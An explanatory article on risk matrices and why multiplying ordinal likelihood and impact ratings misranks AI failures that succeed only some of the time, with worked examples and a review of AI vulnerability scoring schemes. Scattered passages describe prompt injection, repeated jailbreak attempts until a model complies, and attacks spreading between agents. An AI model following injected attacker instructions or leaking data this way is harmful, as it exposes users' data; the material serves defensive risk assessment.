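# Likelihood-times-impact scores for AI failures that vary from one attempt to the next

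## What the scores claim and how AI models fail

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood rating and an impact rating into one risk level or score. Health services, aviation regulators, defence ministries and software security teams use versions of it to rank possible failures by urgency, and security researchers now apply it to AI systems too. It fits AI models awkwardly because the likelihood rating has no obvious single value. A model may refuse a request ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth, and how often it complies depends on the wording, the model's settings and how long someone keeps trying.

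### Risk as a product of two ratings

The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It doesn't specify how to combine them, but they are usually multiplied. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, starts from the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact". When the inputs are a real probability and a real amount of loss, the product is the expected loss. For example, a failure that has a one-in-ten chance of happening this year and would cost $50,000 has an expected loss of $5,000. This is the average over many such years, although any particular year brings a loss of either nothing or $50,000. Engineers who assess airliners and nuclear plants in this way add up the products for all the accidents they can identify.

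Most matrices use ratings of likelihood and impact instead of the quantities themselves. A typical example is *Model matrix* (2026), a template from Britain's National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA). A manager rates the consequence of a risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and its likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), then multiplies the two. Scores of 1 to 3 count as low risk, 4 to 6 as moderate, 8 to 12 as high and 15 to 25 as extreme. The bands skip 7, 13 and 14 because no pair of ratings produces them. The CAA, the UK aviation regulator, uses a grid with the same products. The NPSA template uses one consequence scale for eight kinds of harm, so a 5 can mean a patient's death or a project that runs more than 25 per cent over budget.

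Some schemes define risk as likelihood times impact but don't multiply the two. OWASP has testers rate eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9, such as the attacker's skill and how easy the flaw is to find, and average them. They do the same for impact, then convert both averages to low, medium or high and look up the overall severity in a three-by-three grid. In OWASP's worked example, likelihood is medium, technical impact is high and business impact is low, so the overall severity drops from high to low when the tester uses business impact instead of technical impact. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) assessed the protocols AI agents use to communicate with tools and each other in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied them, but used the product only to find the right cell of a low-medium-high grid.

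*Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, lists what the cells of different risk matrices can contain: a word, a score, a priority category, a risk class, or an expected rate of loss such as £45,000 per year. Only the expected rate of loss is a quantity someone could check against events.

All these schemes are used to decide what to fix first. NPSA tells managers to use the score to assign priorities for remedial action, choose the level of the organisation that will manage the risk, and decide whether to accept it. OWASP's procedure ends in a list with the most severe risks at the top. OWASP also cautions about cost, since a $100,000 control that prevents $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay for itself. At a minimum, then, the scores rank failures, so one with a score of 15 should get attention before one with a score of 10. People easily read more into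 the numbers, for instance that a 20 is twice as bad as a 10, but whether that is justified depends on the kind of scale used for the ratings.

### What arithmetic a rating permits

The standard account of measurement scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and the rule determines which calculations make sense.

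An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the gaps between numbers have no fixed size. Any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, so 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be 1, 2, 3, 10, 100. The same items stay at the median and other percentiles after such a relabelling, but the mean can move to a different place in the order.

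An interval scale orders values and also has equal steps between them. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Means and differences are therefore meaningful, but ratios are not, because the zero point is a convention. The ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

A ratio scale has a true zero and allows all ordinary arithmetic. Lengths, sums of money, counts of conversations and probabilities are all measured on ratio scales, so a probability of 0.2 is twice a probability of 0.1. Stevens also describes a nominal scale, on which numerals are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the principle behind all these scales, which is that one should use only statistics that stay the same whichever legitimate set of numbers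 one picks.

The ratings in a risk matrix are ordinal, meaning that they rank outcomes without measuring the differences between them. In the NPSA template, a legal claim rates 2 if it is under £10,000, 3 if it is £10,000 to £100,000, 4 if it is £100,000 to £1 million, and 5 if it is over £1 million, so each step multiplies the money by about ten. A claim of £500,000 rates 4 and a claim of £5,000 rates 2, although the first is a hundred times the second. The mean of those ratings is 3, but the mean of the claims is £252,500, which rates 4. Multiplication requires a stronger scale than averaging does, because both numbers must carry ratio information, and multiplying ordinal ratings can put risks in the wrong order.

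Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply the rules today disregard the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that taking means of ordinal data often leads to useful results, and thought that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. But he warned that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. That warning is hard to dispute for the claims ratings, where the template prints the sizes of the steps.

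### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The model then computes new probabilities based on the text so far, including the chosen token, so a small early difference can change everything after it. For example, if the first few tokens happen to open a refusal, the rest of the reply will usually be a refusal too.

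A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the services through which companies sell access to models still return varying output at temperature 0, although in theory that setting removes the randomness. The lab's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with the load. Changing the batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. Customers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies'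 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models' refusals change from one run to the next. He put 876 harmful requests to four open models, each at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws). That made 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in all. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. An average of 7.8% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0.

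Some of these changes are mild. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that flipped across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models change their responses. They do show that two tests of the same request can give different verdicts.

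Replies vary with context as well as by chance. The probabilities that the model computes depend on all the text it is given, including the exact wording of the request, the earlier conversation, any retrieved documents, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Subject matter makes a large difference. Larsen sorted his requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89.3% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. An attacker can also manipulate the context. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, lists the model's context and its retrieved documents among the major points of exposure.

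Unlike an AI failure that varies from one attempt to the next, a conventional software bug recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. For example, a billing program might crash every time it runs on 29 February and never on other dates. Some bugs look random because they depend on the exact timing of two processes, but an engineer who reproduces the timing reproduces the crash. The uncertainty is whether the conditions will occur or an attacker will find them. This is consistent with OWASP's definition of likelihood as a rough measure of how likely an attacker is to uncover and exploit a vulnerability. An attacker who has found a reliable exploit for an ordinary bug can expect it to work again.

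Even under conditions that can make a language model fail, it fails only some of the time. The same request may work once and then fail on the next five tries. Alhajjar and colleagues sorted the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes and traced most of them to statistical learning, whereas ordinary software flaws come from discrete errors in code. They judge that many of these weaknesses can be only partly patched. A developer who cannot remove a failure may still make it rarer, so it is useful to measure how often the failure still happens after a repair.

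### Rates, judges and exposure

The basic quantity is the per-attempt success rate, *p*, which is the probability that one attempt on a given request produces the failure. "Success" means success for an attacker, but *p* also applies to failures that nobody is trying to cause, where the attempt is an ordinary conversation. Testers can't observe *p* directly, so they estimate it by repeating the attempt. For example, 3 failures in 200 tries suggest a *p* of about 1.5%. The estimate applies only to that request and configuration. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the configuration, including the system prompt, the temperature and the maximum length of the reply, part of their formula for this probability.

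A judge also has to decide which outputs count as failures. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain phrases, or another model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the standard it is supposed to apply, such as a company's written policy as an expert would interpret it. The standard itself can be poor. They give the example of a standard that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful, which is precise but unrelated to safety. Judges with the same instructions can also disagree, so any reported *p* is a rate according to a particular judge. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 replies, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. For one of the four models he tested, the share of requests that flipped was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other.

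Published tests more often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested requests on which the judge counted an attack as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the figure is a share of the attacker's goals. The number of tries per goal can vary from test to test. ASR@N allows N attempts on each request and counts the request as a success if any of them works. With a single attempt per request, the ASR estimates the average of *p* over the tested requests but doesn't show how *p* varies between them. An ASR@1 of 20% on a hundred requests could come from a model that fails one time in five on every request, or from one that always fails on twenty of the requests and never on the other eighty.

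*p* and ASR don't measure exposure, which is the number of conversations or attack attempts in real use in which the failure could occur over a stated period. Older matrices account for exposure indirectly by giving likelihood over a period of time. NPSA prefers a frequency and otherwise accepts the probability of the event within a set time frame, such as the lifetime of a project or one episode of patient care. MOD's quantitative example gives likelihood per year on one site. A laboratory test of an AI model gives a rate per attempt, so entering that rate in a matrix as the likelihood leaves out the number of attempts.

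### Three failures of one customer-service agent

In an invented example, a company runs an AI customer-service agent that handles 1,000,000 conversations a year, and its risk team needs to rank three possible failures.

Failure A is a false refund promise. It occurs in 2% of conversations and costs the company $5 each time.

Failure B is a data leak, in which an attacker gets the agent to release a particular body of data, the target. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, whatever the target. The first success against a target costs $500,000, and later successes against the same target add nothing. One attacker makes 1,000 attempts a year, all against one target.

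Failure C is also a data leak, with the same cost and the same attacker as B. In C, 0.2% of targets leak data on half of the attempts against them, and the other 99.8% never do.

| | Failure A: false refund promise | Failure B: data leak, uniform | Failure C: data leak, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2% of conversations | 0.1% of attempts on every target | 50% of attempts on 0.2% of targets, 0% on the rest |
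| Cost | $5 each time | $500,000 once | $500,000 once |
| Exposure per year | 1,000,000 conversations | 1,000 attempts by one attacker at one target | 1,000 attempts by one attacker at one target |

Averaged over all targets, the success rate for C is 0.1% per attempt, the same as for B.

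## How multiplying ratings distorts a ranking

### Scoring the three failures

The company's risk team now puts its three failures into a five-by-five matrix. The team divides the likelihood bands at 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 50% per attempt, and the impact bands at $100, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. Failure A, the false refund promise, rates 3 for likelihood and 1 for impact, so it scores 3. Failures B and C, the two data leaks, each rate 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, so each scores 8. Under the NPSA template's bands, A is a low risk and both leaks are high risks.

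The expected losses over a year are about $100,000 for A, $316,000 for B and $1,000 for C. B and C have the same score even though B's expected loss is about 300 times C's. This is called range compression (giving the same rating to risks of very different size). C also scores higher than A, even though C's expected loss is a hundredth of A's. This is called a ranking reversal (giving the higher rating to the smaller risk).

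Part of the problem comes from the likelihood rating itself, before any multiplication. A per-attempt rate leaves out exposure, and C's average rate doesn't describe any actual target. The team could instead rate the chance that each failure happens at least once in the year, using the same cutoffs. That chance is almost 100% for A, about 63% for B and 0.2% for C.

| Likelihood × impact | Failure A | Failure B | Failure C |
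|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood rated per attempt | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Likelihood rated per year | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

This separates B from C, but C still outranks A. The top likelihood band covers every chance above 50%, so a failure that happens 20,000 times a year can't get a higher likelihood rating than one that happens once. If the team rates A's impact by the year's total of $100,000 instead of the $5 for each promise, A's score rises to 15 or 20, depending on which impact band includes exactly $100,000, even though the company loses the same amount of money.

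### Compression, reversal and poor resolution

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that errors like these follow from the mathematics of matrices in general. One of Cox's examples, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), resembles the comparison of A with C. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating. It would therefore rank as a high risk and the one-ounce spill as a medium one. Yet the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other leak.

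Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of random pairs of risks, giving less than 10% as an example. A matrix can't order two risks in the same cell. It also can't reliably order two risks in different cells if the largest risks in the lower-rated cell exceed the smallest risks in the higher-rated one. For example, suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 on a 2-by-2 grid split at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. High risks then have products from 0.25 to 1, medium risks from 0 to 0.5, and low risks from 0 to 0.25. The order is certain to be right only when a high risk is compared with a low one, which happens in one random pair in eight if risks are spread evenly over the grid.

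When consequences are uncertain, choosing a severity category takes judgement, and according to Cox, different users may give the same risks opposite ratings. Cox adds that the categories are a poor guide to spending, and the two axes do leave out both the cost of a fix and its effect.

### Conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox proposed three conditions that a matrix should meet to avoid the worst errors. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them for a grid with green cells for the lowest risks, yellow for the middle and red for the highest.

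- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a line that rises from a green cell to a red one, with likelihood and impact both increasing, passes through a cell that is neither. A small change therefore can't turn the lowest rating into the highest.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal risk are curves and cell edges are straight, so Cox enforces it only for red and green.

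These conditions leave very little choice of colours. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. The curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge slopes downward, so part of the green cell would lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it, and some green risks would be larger than some red ones. Red can't appear in the bottom row or the left column either, because the lowest band on each scale reaches down to zero, and a risk is small if either its likelihood or its impact is close to zero.

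Under Cox's theorem, the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the next column and row can't contain red. A three-by-three grid with three colours therefore has only one permitted pattern: five green cells, three yellow, and one red in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

The NPSA template breaks this rule. A catastrophic event rated as rare scores 5, which counts as moderate, whereas Cox's pattern would put it in the lowest category. A manager could reasonably prefer the template, because "rare" might mean one chance in a thousand, and a thousandth of a catastrophe can still be a large expected loss. Cox's argument for a green bottom row depends on the lowest band reaching zero, so it doesn't hold if the band starts above zero.

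### When likelihood falls as severity rises

A matrix does worst when the severe risks are the unlikely ones. In Cox's example, which uses the same 2-by-2 grid, each risk's probability equals a constant minus its severity. If the constant is 0.75, a risk with severity 0.1 has probability 0.65, so it rates medium, and its product is 0.065. A risk with severity 0.6 has probability 0.15, so it also rates medium, with a product of 0.09. A risk with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35 and rates low because both values are under 0.5, but its product of 0.14 is the largest of the three.

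The same thing happens along the whole line, where the product is severity × (0.75 − severity). It equals 0.125 at severities of 0.25 and 0.5 and peaks at about 0.141 halfway between them. The risks between those two severities rate low and all the others rate medium, so every low risk is larger than every medium one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

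A negative correlation makes complete reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the position of the line matters as well as its slope. If probability equals 1.25 minus severity, the middle stretch falls in the high cell instead of the low one, and every risk rated high is larger than every risk rated medium. In a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), Cox says that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together, but that negative correlation "may be common in practice".

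Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. For twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, they used Canadian estimates of frequency and assigned severities from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, so the data met Cox's requirement. The matrix gave the same low rating to infections whose products of frequency and severity ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. But no infection rated low had a larger product than one rated medium.

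None of the twelve had a frequency in the middle of the range, so Vatanpour and colleagues generated four extra points from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these rated medium, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a product of 3 rated low. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. The severity figures were judgements to the nearest power of ten, so the products are also rough.

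The likelihood and impact of AI failures could well be negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation wherever risk management has already made the serious hazards rare, and the same would hold if AI developers work hardest on preventing the gravest outputs. In the invented example, the $5 failure is 20 times as frequent per attempt as the $500,000 ones. Larsen's refusal tests are slight evidence of the same pattern, because answers about copyrighted material were far less stable than answers about self-harm. But stable answers may mean that a model consistently complies, not that it consistently refuses.

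Attackers, however, may make severe failures more frequent over a year, because they choose their targets and the most valuable data may attract the most attempts. Finding out whether costlier failures are rarer would take measured rates and costs for many failures of the same system, and such public data seem to be scarce. A risk team can at least check its own list by sorting the failures by cost and seeing whether the rates fall as the costs rise.

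### Changing the labels can change the order

When ordinal ratings are multiplied, the ranking can depend on how the bands are numbered. A risk with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores 10, and a risk rated 3 for both scores 9, so the first ranks higher. If the same likelihood bands are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, the first risk still scores 10, but the second scores 4 × 3 = 12 and ranks higher. Both numberings are valid because an ordinal scale only requires that the numbers keep the bands in order.

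Krisper tabulates numberings that designers can choose for such scales, including 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Others start at zero or are centred on it, and multiplying these gives strange results. If labels run from 0 to 4, every risk in the lowest likelihood band scores 0, even if its impact is catastrophic. If they run from −2 to 2, the mildest and least likely risk scores −2 × −2 = 4, the same as the most severe and most likely one.

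If one risk rates at least as high as another on both scales, and higher on at least one, it has the higher product under any increasing positive labels. Relabelling can change the order only when one risk has the higher likelihood rating and the other has the higher impact rating. On a five-by-five grid, this is true of 100 of the 300 possible pairs of different cells. These are also the hard cases, in which a team has to weigh a frequent mild failure against a rare severe one.

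### Thirty petroleum papers

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel checked published examples from petroleum engineering, where risk matrices are widely used. They searched the OnePetro database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices, 407 of them from 2000 or later. Among these, 68 both promoted matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. After removing papers that repeated an example, they had 30.

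All 30 grids broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, the colour scheme meant that a risk in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than risks in red cells. For example, on a grid of this kind, a 5% chance of losing $250 million (an expected loss of $12.5 million) is yellow, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million (an expected loss of $11.25 million) is red.

In the six papers with enough detail to show how raters used the scales, 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the consequence scores fell in the middle of the scale, such as 2 to 4 out of 5. Raters who avoid the ends use fewer cells, which adds to the compression. The papers also defined the same words differently. One defined an event as "frequent" if it occurred more than once a year, and another if it occurred more than once in ten years.

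Thomas and colleagues rated three possible outcomes of a drilling case from 1 to 6 on both scales. In the first line of the table, 6 is the worst rating, as is usual. In the second, 1 is the worst, so the lowest product is the most urgent. Five of the 30 papers used this reversed scale.

| | Severe loss of drilling fluid | Well-control problem | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if 6 is worst | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) |
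| Score if 1 is worst | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The probabilities are 40%, 10% and 5%. For a later test, Thomas and colleagues used losses of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million. Multiplying each probability by its loss gives expected losses of $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million, so the usual scoring ranks the three outcomes in reverse order. The $50 million blowout figure is an assumption, because the top band covers every loss above $20 million, and a $50 billion disaster would also score 6.

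The boundaries between bands mattered as much as the direction of the scale. Thomas and colleagues redrew the probability bands so that each upper limit was a fixed multiple of the one below, starting from 1%. The well-control problem ranked first when the multiple was 2.15 and last when it was 2.2.

Dividing the proportional change in the real quantity by the proportional change in the score shows how far scores understate differences. A ratio of 1 means no distortion. Going from 3 to 4 on the drilling case's consequence scale raises the score by a third, but the loss at the middle of the band rises from $625,000 to $3 million, so the ratio is 11.4. On one paper's probability scale, the ratio averaged 5,935.

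The review covered only papers that recommend matrices, so it can't show how often working engineers make worse decisions by using them. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. They acknowledge that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any approach that gets people to discuss the risks will help.

### How people read a matrix

A sound matrix can still fail if its readers misunderstand the scales. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this in two online experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two invented flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing them, such as which risk had fallen the most after protective work. The likelihood bands followed the UK's National Risk Register, where each band is about five times as likely as the one below.

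In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats. Average scores out of 18 were 7.60 for a standard matrix, 7.20 for a matrix with square cells, 7.75 for a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, and 7.21 for a short text. Only the matrix with growing cells led to significantly higher scores than the text, and the effect was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, varied the numbers on the scales. Some participants saw bands labelled 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, although the instructions told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. The first group averaged 7.61 out of 18 and the second 10.39. The second group's advantage remained substantial when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the labels. Using a matrix mattered much less than changing the numbers. One group that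 read the 1-to-625 labels in a text averaged 10.91, about the same as the groups that saw them on a matrix.

The experiments suggest that labels of 1 to 5 lead readers to underestimate the gaps between bands. But most participants had little experience of matrices, and each saw only one or two risks at a time, so the results may not predict how a professional team reads a full grid. Colours can mislead too. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, by Sutherland and Protopopescu, describes a later study in which people tended to favour changes that moved a risk into a cell of another colour, and the most numerate participants were the most likely to do so.

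### The case for matrices

A group can fill in a risk matrix quickly and cheaply, with very little data. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that the discussion matrices prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. In one example, a team assesses the risk of someone slipping on water from a leaking pipe in the kitchen. The team first rates it unlikely, but filling in the matrix leads them to check the incident reports, where they find more than seven cases in ten years, so they raise the rating.

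Talbot accepts Cox's four criticisms but thinks most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix alone. Talbot recommends that a team first define each risk precisely, including its cause and consequences, and define the likelihood and impact bands explicitly. The team should choose remedies separately, by comparing their costs and benefits. Calling a plumber about a pipe, for example, costs little enough to be worthwhile even when the risk is low. Used this way, the scores only have to sort risks into rough groups, because any risk in the top ten needs attention and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth.

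A team with good estimates of likelihood and loss can multiply them directly and order most pairs of risks, so Talbot's further claim that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs is too strong. But if the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100, the product could be just as wrong, and its apparent precision may hide the error. Vatanpour and colleagues, who confirmed Cox's concern, still advise against abandoning matrices wholesale and want the results to inform decisions but not determine them.

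This defence is strongest where nobody can measure anything, but testers can often measure an AI model's per-attempt failure rate. Exposure and cost are harder to measure, and a matrix may still help a team discuss them. That is a poor reason to convert a measured rate of 0.1% into a rating of 2. The defence also supports rough sorting better than fine ranking, and even rough sorting went wrong in the invented example, where the leak with an expected loss of $1,000 was rated high and the $100,000 refund problem was rated low.

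### Adding ranks on equal-ratio bands

The best repair keeps the grid but makes each band's upper limit the same multiple, *r*, of its lower limit on both scales. With *r* = 10, for example, the impact bands might run from $1 to $10, from $10 to $100, and so on. The team then adds the two ranks instead of multiplying them. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales of this kind because they distinguish better between hazards of very different sizes.

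Adding the two ranks works because going up one rank on either scale multiplies the expected loss by about *r*. If the ranks start at 1 and add up to *k*, the expected loss is between *r*ᵏ⁻² and *r*ᵏ times the smallest expected loss on the grid.

- Two risks with equal sums can differ by a factor of up to *r*².
- Two risks with neighbouring sums can be in the wrong order, by a factor of up to *r*.
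- Two risks whose sums are at least two apart can't be in the wrong order, because the range for the lower sum ends where the range for the higher one begins, or before it.

For example, with *r* = 10, a 9% chance of losing $90,000 is an expected loss of $8,100. An 11% chance of losing $11,000 is an expected loss of $1,210, but its ratings add up to one more because 11% falls in the next likelihood band. Smaller ratios reduce these errors but require more bands. Covering a millionfold range takes six bands with *r* = 10 and about twenty with *r* = 2, and few raters could choose confidently among twenty bands.

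For the guarantee to hold, both scales need the same ratio between steps, or a step on one will count for too much. Open-ended bands at the top or bottom also break it, since no finite ratio covers "more than $1 million". Adding ordinary ratings doesn't give the same protection. It can also rank risks differently from multiplying, although Talbot, who adds ratings in an example matrix, remarks that multiplying would give the same priorities. Ratings of 1 and 5 have a larger sum but a smaller product than 2 and 3.

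According to Krisper, ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, already adds logarithmic ranks for severity, exposure to the hazardous situation, and how well the driver can control it. If all three scales used the same ratio *r*, risks with equal sums could differ by a factor of up to *r*³, and only sums at least three apart would be safe to rank. Krisper objects that raters can define exposure either by how often the situation occurs or by how much of the driving time it takes up, and the choice can change the result. A borderline decision can lower the required safety level by one grade and halve the development work.

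The repair works well for the three failures if the team starts from yearly frequencies. Let *r* = 10, with frequency bands starting at 0.001 events a year and impact bands starting at $1. A happens 20,000 times a year at $5, so its ranks are 8 and 1. B has about 0.63 first successes a year at $500,000, so its ranks are 3 and 6. C has 0.002 a year at the same cost, so its ranks are 1 and 6. The sums are 9, 9 and 7. A and B tie although B's expected loss is about three times A's, and C is now last. If the team used per-attempt rates instead, B and C would tie again, because changing the bands can't restore information missing from the likelihood estimate.

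## How current AI scoring schemes treat randomness

Most published schemes for scoring AI failures have no input for a measured failure rate. Some include randomness, but as a trait of the system that an assessor rates from a description.

This matters less for a severity score than for a risk score. A severity score rates how much harm a flaw could allow and how easily an attacker could use it, so it can leave out the per-attempt success rate and the exposure without being wrong. A risk score should also reflect how often the harm will happen in a particular system over a stated period. But organisations also use severity scores to decide what to fix first, which should depend on risk.

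### Severity scores for ordinary software

Several AI schemes start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical. An assessor records how an attacker would reach the system, how complex the attack is, what access it needs, whether it depends on a user doing something, and how much damage it would do.

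None of these inputs is a success rate. The closest is attack requirements, an input in version 4.0 that covers, among other things, attacks that may need several launches to succeed. It has only two values, so an attack that needs two launches gets the same value as one that needs two thousand.

Microsoft rates AI flaws with a table, called a bug bar, rather than a formula. The table assigns each type of flaw a severity based mainly on its consequences. In prompt injection, for example, text from an untrusted source gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. Microsoft rates this critical if it exposes another user's data without that user doing anything, and important (one grade lower) if the user has to click on something. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but doesn't explain how.

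Reliability explicitly matters in only one part of the table, which covers attacks that use a model's answers to infer its training data, its design or other users' inputs. These count only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence/accuracy". Microsoft uses the table to triage reported bugs, and it is reasonable to do that by consequences, since a company often has to decide whether to fix a leak before anyone knows how often attackers will try it. However, the table can't separate failures B and C, because both would be critical if the attack needed no action by another user.

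Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether older scoring systems could tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, and scored them with CVSS, OWASP's risk rating, a decision-tree method called SSVC, and DREAD, which includes a rating for how reliably an attack can be repeated. Three language models proposed the ratings, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning behind them. The scores varied little between attacks. The researchers concluded that many of the systems' factors suit such attacks poorly, especially factors with fixed lists of values, as in CVSS.

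The evidence for this is weak because averaging three sets of ratings can itself pull scores together, and the study had no independent measure of how dangerous each attack was. The researchers also tried their method on nine known software flaws. The models' CVSS entries fully matched the existing ones for seven flaws, but their SSVC entries fully matched for only one.

### Non-determinism as a trait of the agent

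Schemes designed for AI have since appeared. In March 2026, OWASP published version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. Its premise is that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. For example, a database flaw does more damage if an agent can read the exposed data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

The assessor starts from a CVSS score and rates ten traits of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The traits include autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and non-determinism, which is how much the agent's output varies for identical inputs. The formula is:

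AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default), and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker's message passes through a customer-facing agent and makes other agents fail. The CVSS score is 7.1 and the ten ratings add up to 8, so the agent's traits add 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25 points, giving 9.35, which rounds to 9.4. Non-determinism has the full rating of 1 and contributes 2.9 × 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.28 points. It adds more when the CVSS score is lower, because there is more room below 10.

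| OWASP's example | CVSS | AIVSS if non-determinism is 0 | AIVSS if non-determinism is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual manipulation of an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 6.3 (medium) | 7.1 (high) |
| Failures spreading between agents | 7.1 | 9.1 (critical) | 9.4 (critical) |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | 9.4 | 9.9 (critical) | 9.9 (critical) |

OWASP writes that random behaviour requires "a shift from 'exploitability' to 'probability'", but its formula contains no probability. An attack that works half the time and one that works once in a thousand attempts can both get a rating of 1, because the agent's output varies in both cases. An agent that leaks data every time could get 0, although it is the easiest target of the three. OWASP also sets the CVSS entry for attack requirements to "none" in its ten worked examples, even when the text describes an attack that takes trial and error.

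Test results could influence the mitigation factor, because OWASP reserves the strongest rating for validated defences. But that rating multiplies a score by 0.67, which lowers it by only a third. In the example with a score of 9.4, a defence that cut the success rate from 50% to 1% and one that cut it to 0.001% would both give 6.3. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments.

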